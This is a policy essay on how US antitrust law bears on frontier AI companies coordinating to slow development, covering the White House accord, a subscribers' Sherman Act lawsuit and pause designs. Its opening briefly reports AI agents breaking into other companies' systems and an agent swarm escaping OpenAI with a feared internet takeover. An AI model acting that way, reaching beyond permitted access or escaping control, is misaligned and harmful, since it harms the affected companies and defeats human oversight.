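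The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

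On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI could take over the internet. He proposed three steps to pace development, which he said did not mean halting it. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

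By that evening, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They agreed on the general direction but not on the pace, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

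### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing" (quoted by Basu). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists these as the company's own controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

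The later layers could catch failures in the earlier ones. OpenAI's executives dismissed warnings about monitoring from two employees, and an outside auditor or an independent director would have been harder to ignore. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can overrule its auditors without breaking the law. The accord also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan expects the race to continue. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, and it doesn't protect the companies from the subscribers, because only Congress can change the Sherman Act. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

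The companies kept asking for more. Law360 reported in October that the antitrust exemption the administration called "moat-digging" was broad. In November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and general pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

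Amodei also wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". That seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. The two are consistent if he thinks nobody will meet the conditions, but then the June offer meant less than it seemed to.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up territories, nearly always hurt customers, so courts treat them as illegal "per se", whatever the reason for them. They can also be crimes, punishable by up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only against secret cartels.

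An agreement between competitors to produce less is usually per se illegal, because restricting supply raises prices just as price-fixing does. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Courts sometimes don't judge an agreement between competitors by its form alone. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), American universities had limited how many football games each could show on television. Although this was a plain limit on output, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on rules. It still struck the limit down. AI developers would find the same argument harder to make, since they already sell their products without a joint rule on speed.

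Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a customer had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so only Congress, not a court, could consider whether one industry should be an exception. Cars, medicines and aircraft parts can be dangerous too, and an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the law.

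A judge who follows that reasoning could accept everything in the race models and still rule against the developers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. The scale of the possible harm is the better of these two reasons, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court in 1978.

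Suspicion of joint safety work rests on experience as well as legal doctrine. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to make sure that none of them fitted cleaner equipment before the others. The companies, which had presented the programme as a way to solve the problem faster, settled the case.

### Four ways to organise a pause

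In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme that starts with testing models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and other developers would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The table lists the versions of this scheme that Felstead assesses.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust exposure | Main weakness |
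|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Each developer fears that the others will carry on |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Contract | Developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | A strong contract is also strong evidence of an illegal agreement |
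| Statute | The law requires a pause when a model crosses a threshold | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

A pause needs firm promises, notice to the other developers, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Leaving them out would make an agreement harder to prove, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint lasts only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

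Using an auditor does not solve this by itself. In 2013 a judge found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. An auditor that stopped developer B because developer A had failed a test would raise a similar problem. The auditor could avoid much of this problem by testing every developer's model against the same published standard and stopping only developers whose own models fail.

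Antitrust risk also depends on who is in power. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet tighter emissions limits than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into them but dropped it a few months later. AI developers can't count on a friendly administration to protect them, because state attorneys general and customers can sue even if the federal government doesn't. Felstead had warned in June that fear of class actions and triple damages would discourage cooperation, and the subscribers sued less than three months later.

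### How strong is the subscribers' case?

The plaintiffs say that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' posts as the acceptance, and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs present as proof that he knew the risk. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which they present as proof of intent.

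They don't claim the executives invented the danger. Their lead lawyer said AI could kill everyone if companies controlled its safety through "private self-serving agreements". They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The case depends heavily on what Altman meant when he wrote that he agreed with Amodei. One can agree that an industry should slow down without promising a competitor to do it. The public statements set no pace or dates, and a cartel without terms would be hard to police. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is probably the statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can ask what that work covered.

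The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse AI than they otherwise would have. OpenAI did hold back a model in September, but because of its own safety tests. It released a more advanced one in mid-November. No court had ruled on the claim by early December.

The companies might worry less about damages than about a court order forbidding them to discuss their pace, which would do far more to prevent a slowdown. Suppose 20 million Americans pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown cut the value of their subscriptions by a tenth for a year. Each has lost $24, for a total of $480 million, or $1.44 billion after tripling. Anthropic paid slightly more than that to settle with authors.

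Unfortunately, executives will learn from the suit that they would have been safer saying nothing in public. But the suit also gives customers a way to examine an arrangement between four of the world's most powerful companies. If the talks did stray from safety into prices or release dates, a court is one of the few places where outsiders could find out.

### Waiver, guidance or neither

Altman and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation to begin the work". He is right about outside evaluators, because a company that lets inspectors into its offices doesn't restrict anyone's output. His claim is much less clearly right about limits on speed, which Amodei had in mind when he wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".

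Existing law leaves rivals some room to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that the companies can do more together than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, companies that register a joint research venture risk ordinary damages instead of triple damages. However, that law covers joint research, not agreements to stop.

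The Defense Production Act comes closer to what Amodei wants. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the attorney general renews it. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. But such an agreement needs the administration's support, and the current administration has mocked the idea.

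The Justice Department and the FTC are already consulting on new guidance about cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests they use it to specify when a joint pause would be judged under the rule of reason. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be cleaner, though unlikely soon. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because he thinks any mechanism must have conditions that prevent its use as cover for ordinary collusion.

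Others distrust the request for an exemption itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", although they too offer a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company that fears a race might reasonably want both, but Ferguson's suspicion is more plausible if the companies did ask for a broad exemption after Amodei had called for a narrow one.

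Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to who is proposing the solution. Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell shares when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader, whether or not its fears are sincere.

The guidance that Felstead suggests is the easiest of these remedies to get and the easiest to withdraw if companies abuse it. But it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. An American waiver would not help in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, no authority grants waivers. Companies there must judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it, and the European Commission can fine those that judge wrongly.

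Sacks would give the companies neither an exemption nor a regulator. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Fortune (2026) reported that he had earlier dismissed a federal testing agency as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Each company could still slow down alone, but in Gan's model that achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, and if they slowed down together they would risk another lawsuit.

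### Would shared rules protect the leaders?

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process that drug companies designed to be so expensive that no cheap generic drug could reach the market. It warns in particular that the government could block open-weight models.

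The cost of testing is probably the weakest part of this charge because, as with news licences, anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to comply with the rules. The burden would matter if the rules reached smaller developers. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

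Official discretion is more worrying. Nolan describes how, during the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and allowed the release of others, with few rules or explanations. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The restrictions affected the leading companies first, so the episode is poor evidence that they had captured the government. But unpublished standards would be worse for a small developer, which can't send people to Washington to find out what officials want, as a large company can. It has to guess, and its investors can't tell whether it will be allowed to sell its product.

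The effect of a speed limit on rivalry also depends on its form. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a rival's scores 80. If the rule lets each improve by 10 per cent a year, they reach 110 and 88 after a year, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 105 until safeguards improve, the leader soon has to stop and the rival can catch up. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of wanting to freeze the race can check which of these rules it supports. A ceiling would slow the leader most and keep leads short, which would make rivals a better check on each other.

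### Designing rules that newcomers can meet

Publishing the tests would solve much of the problem of discretion. A newcomer could see what its model had to pass, and outsiders could complain if a requirement served only to exclude. It also matters who writes the tests. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the model electrical code and vote against allowing plastic pipe, which lost by four votes. A competitor sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to grant immunity to the steel company responsible. An AI standard written only by the six signatories of the White House accord would deserve the same suspicion.

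Outside auditors can also help by examining each developer's secret plans and telling the others only whether that developer passed. The companies then have less reason to meet and less chance to discuss prices. Large developers still have an advantage unless small ones can afford the audits, so a government might pay for the first audit or charge according to revenue. The government should also choose the auditor, for the same reason as with car inspections.

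Size thresholds are the most direct answer to the fear that rules will hurt small companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has also argued that rules should go easier on small companies that aren't at the frontier, according to Lawfare. But a threshold can't protect start-ups from every effect of a rule. Many build on models made by bigger companies, and would be worse off if a rule discouraged those companies from publishing their weights. A revenue threshold can also leave out a small company with a dangerous model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but someone would have to test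 each model to find out whether it meets the threshold.

An expiry date matters most for an antitrust exemption. Congress exempted insurers from much of antitrust law in 1945 and did not end the exemption for health insurers until 2021. To renew an exemption that expired after a year or two, AI developers would have to show what they had done with it. Technical definitions need expiry dates too, because a rule written around today's models may soon cover the wrong ones.

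Amodei's latest proposal does reasonably well by these standards. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum states could exceed and keeps companies liable for harm even if they have obeyed it. A company interested only in protecting itself would ask for the opposite on both points. But a bill can change a great deal before it passes, and the companies' lobbyists would have most reason to trade away these two provisions, which burden the companies most.

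### How much time could they buy?

Even a lawful slowdown with fair rules could not last long if it covered only American companies. Amodei accepts that their lead over China limits how far they can slow down. Suppose they are six months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. After a year, the Americans have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is gone. The Americans have gained six extra months for safety work, the same length of time as their original lead.

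Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically dangerous. An American lead of some months is too short for that unless export controls lengthen it or China slows down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits at home would slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. It therefore recommends starting with domestic regulation and widening it into an international agreement later. Starting at home would also give American inspectors time to learn how to tell whether a developer has really slowed down, and no agreement with China could work without that skill.
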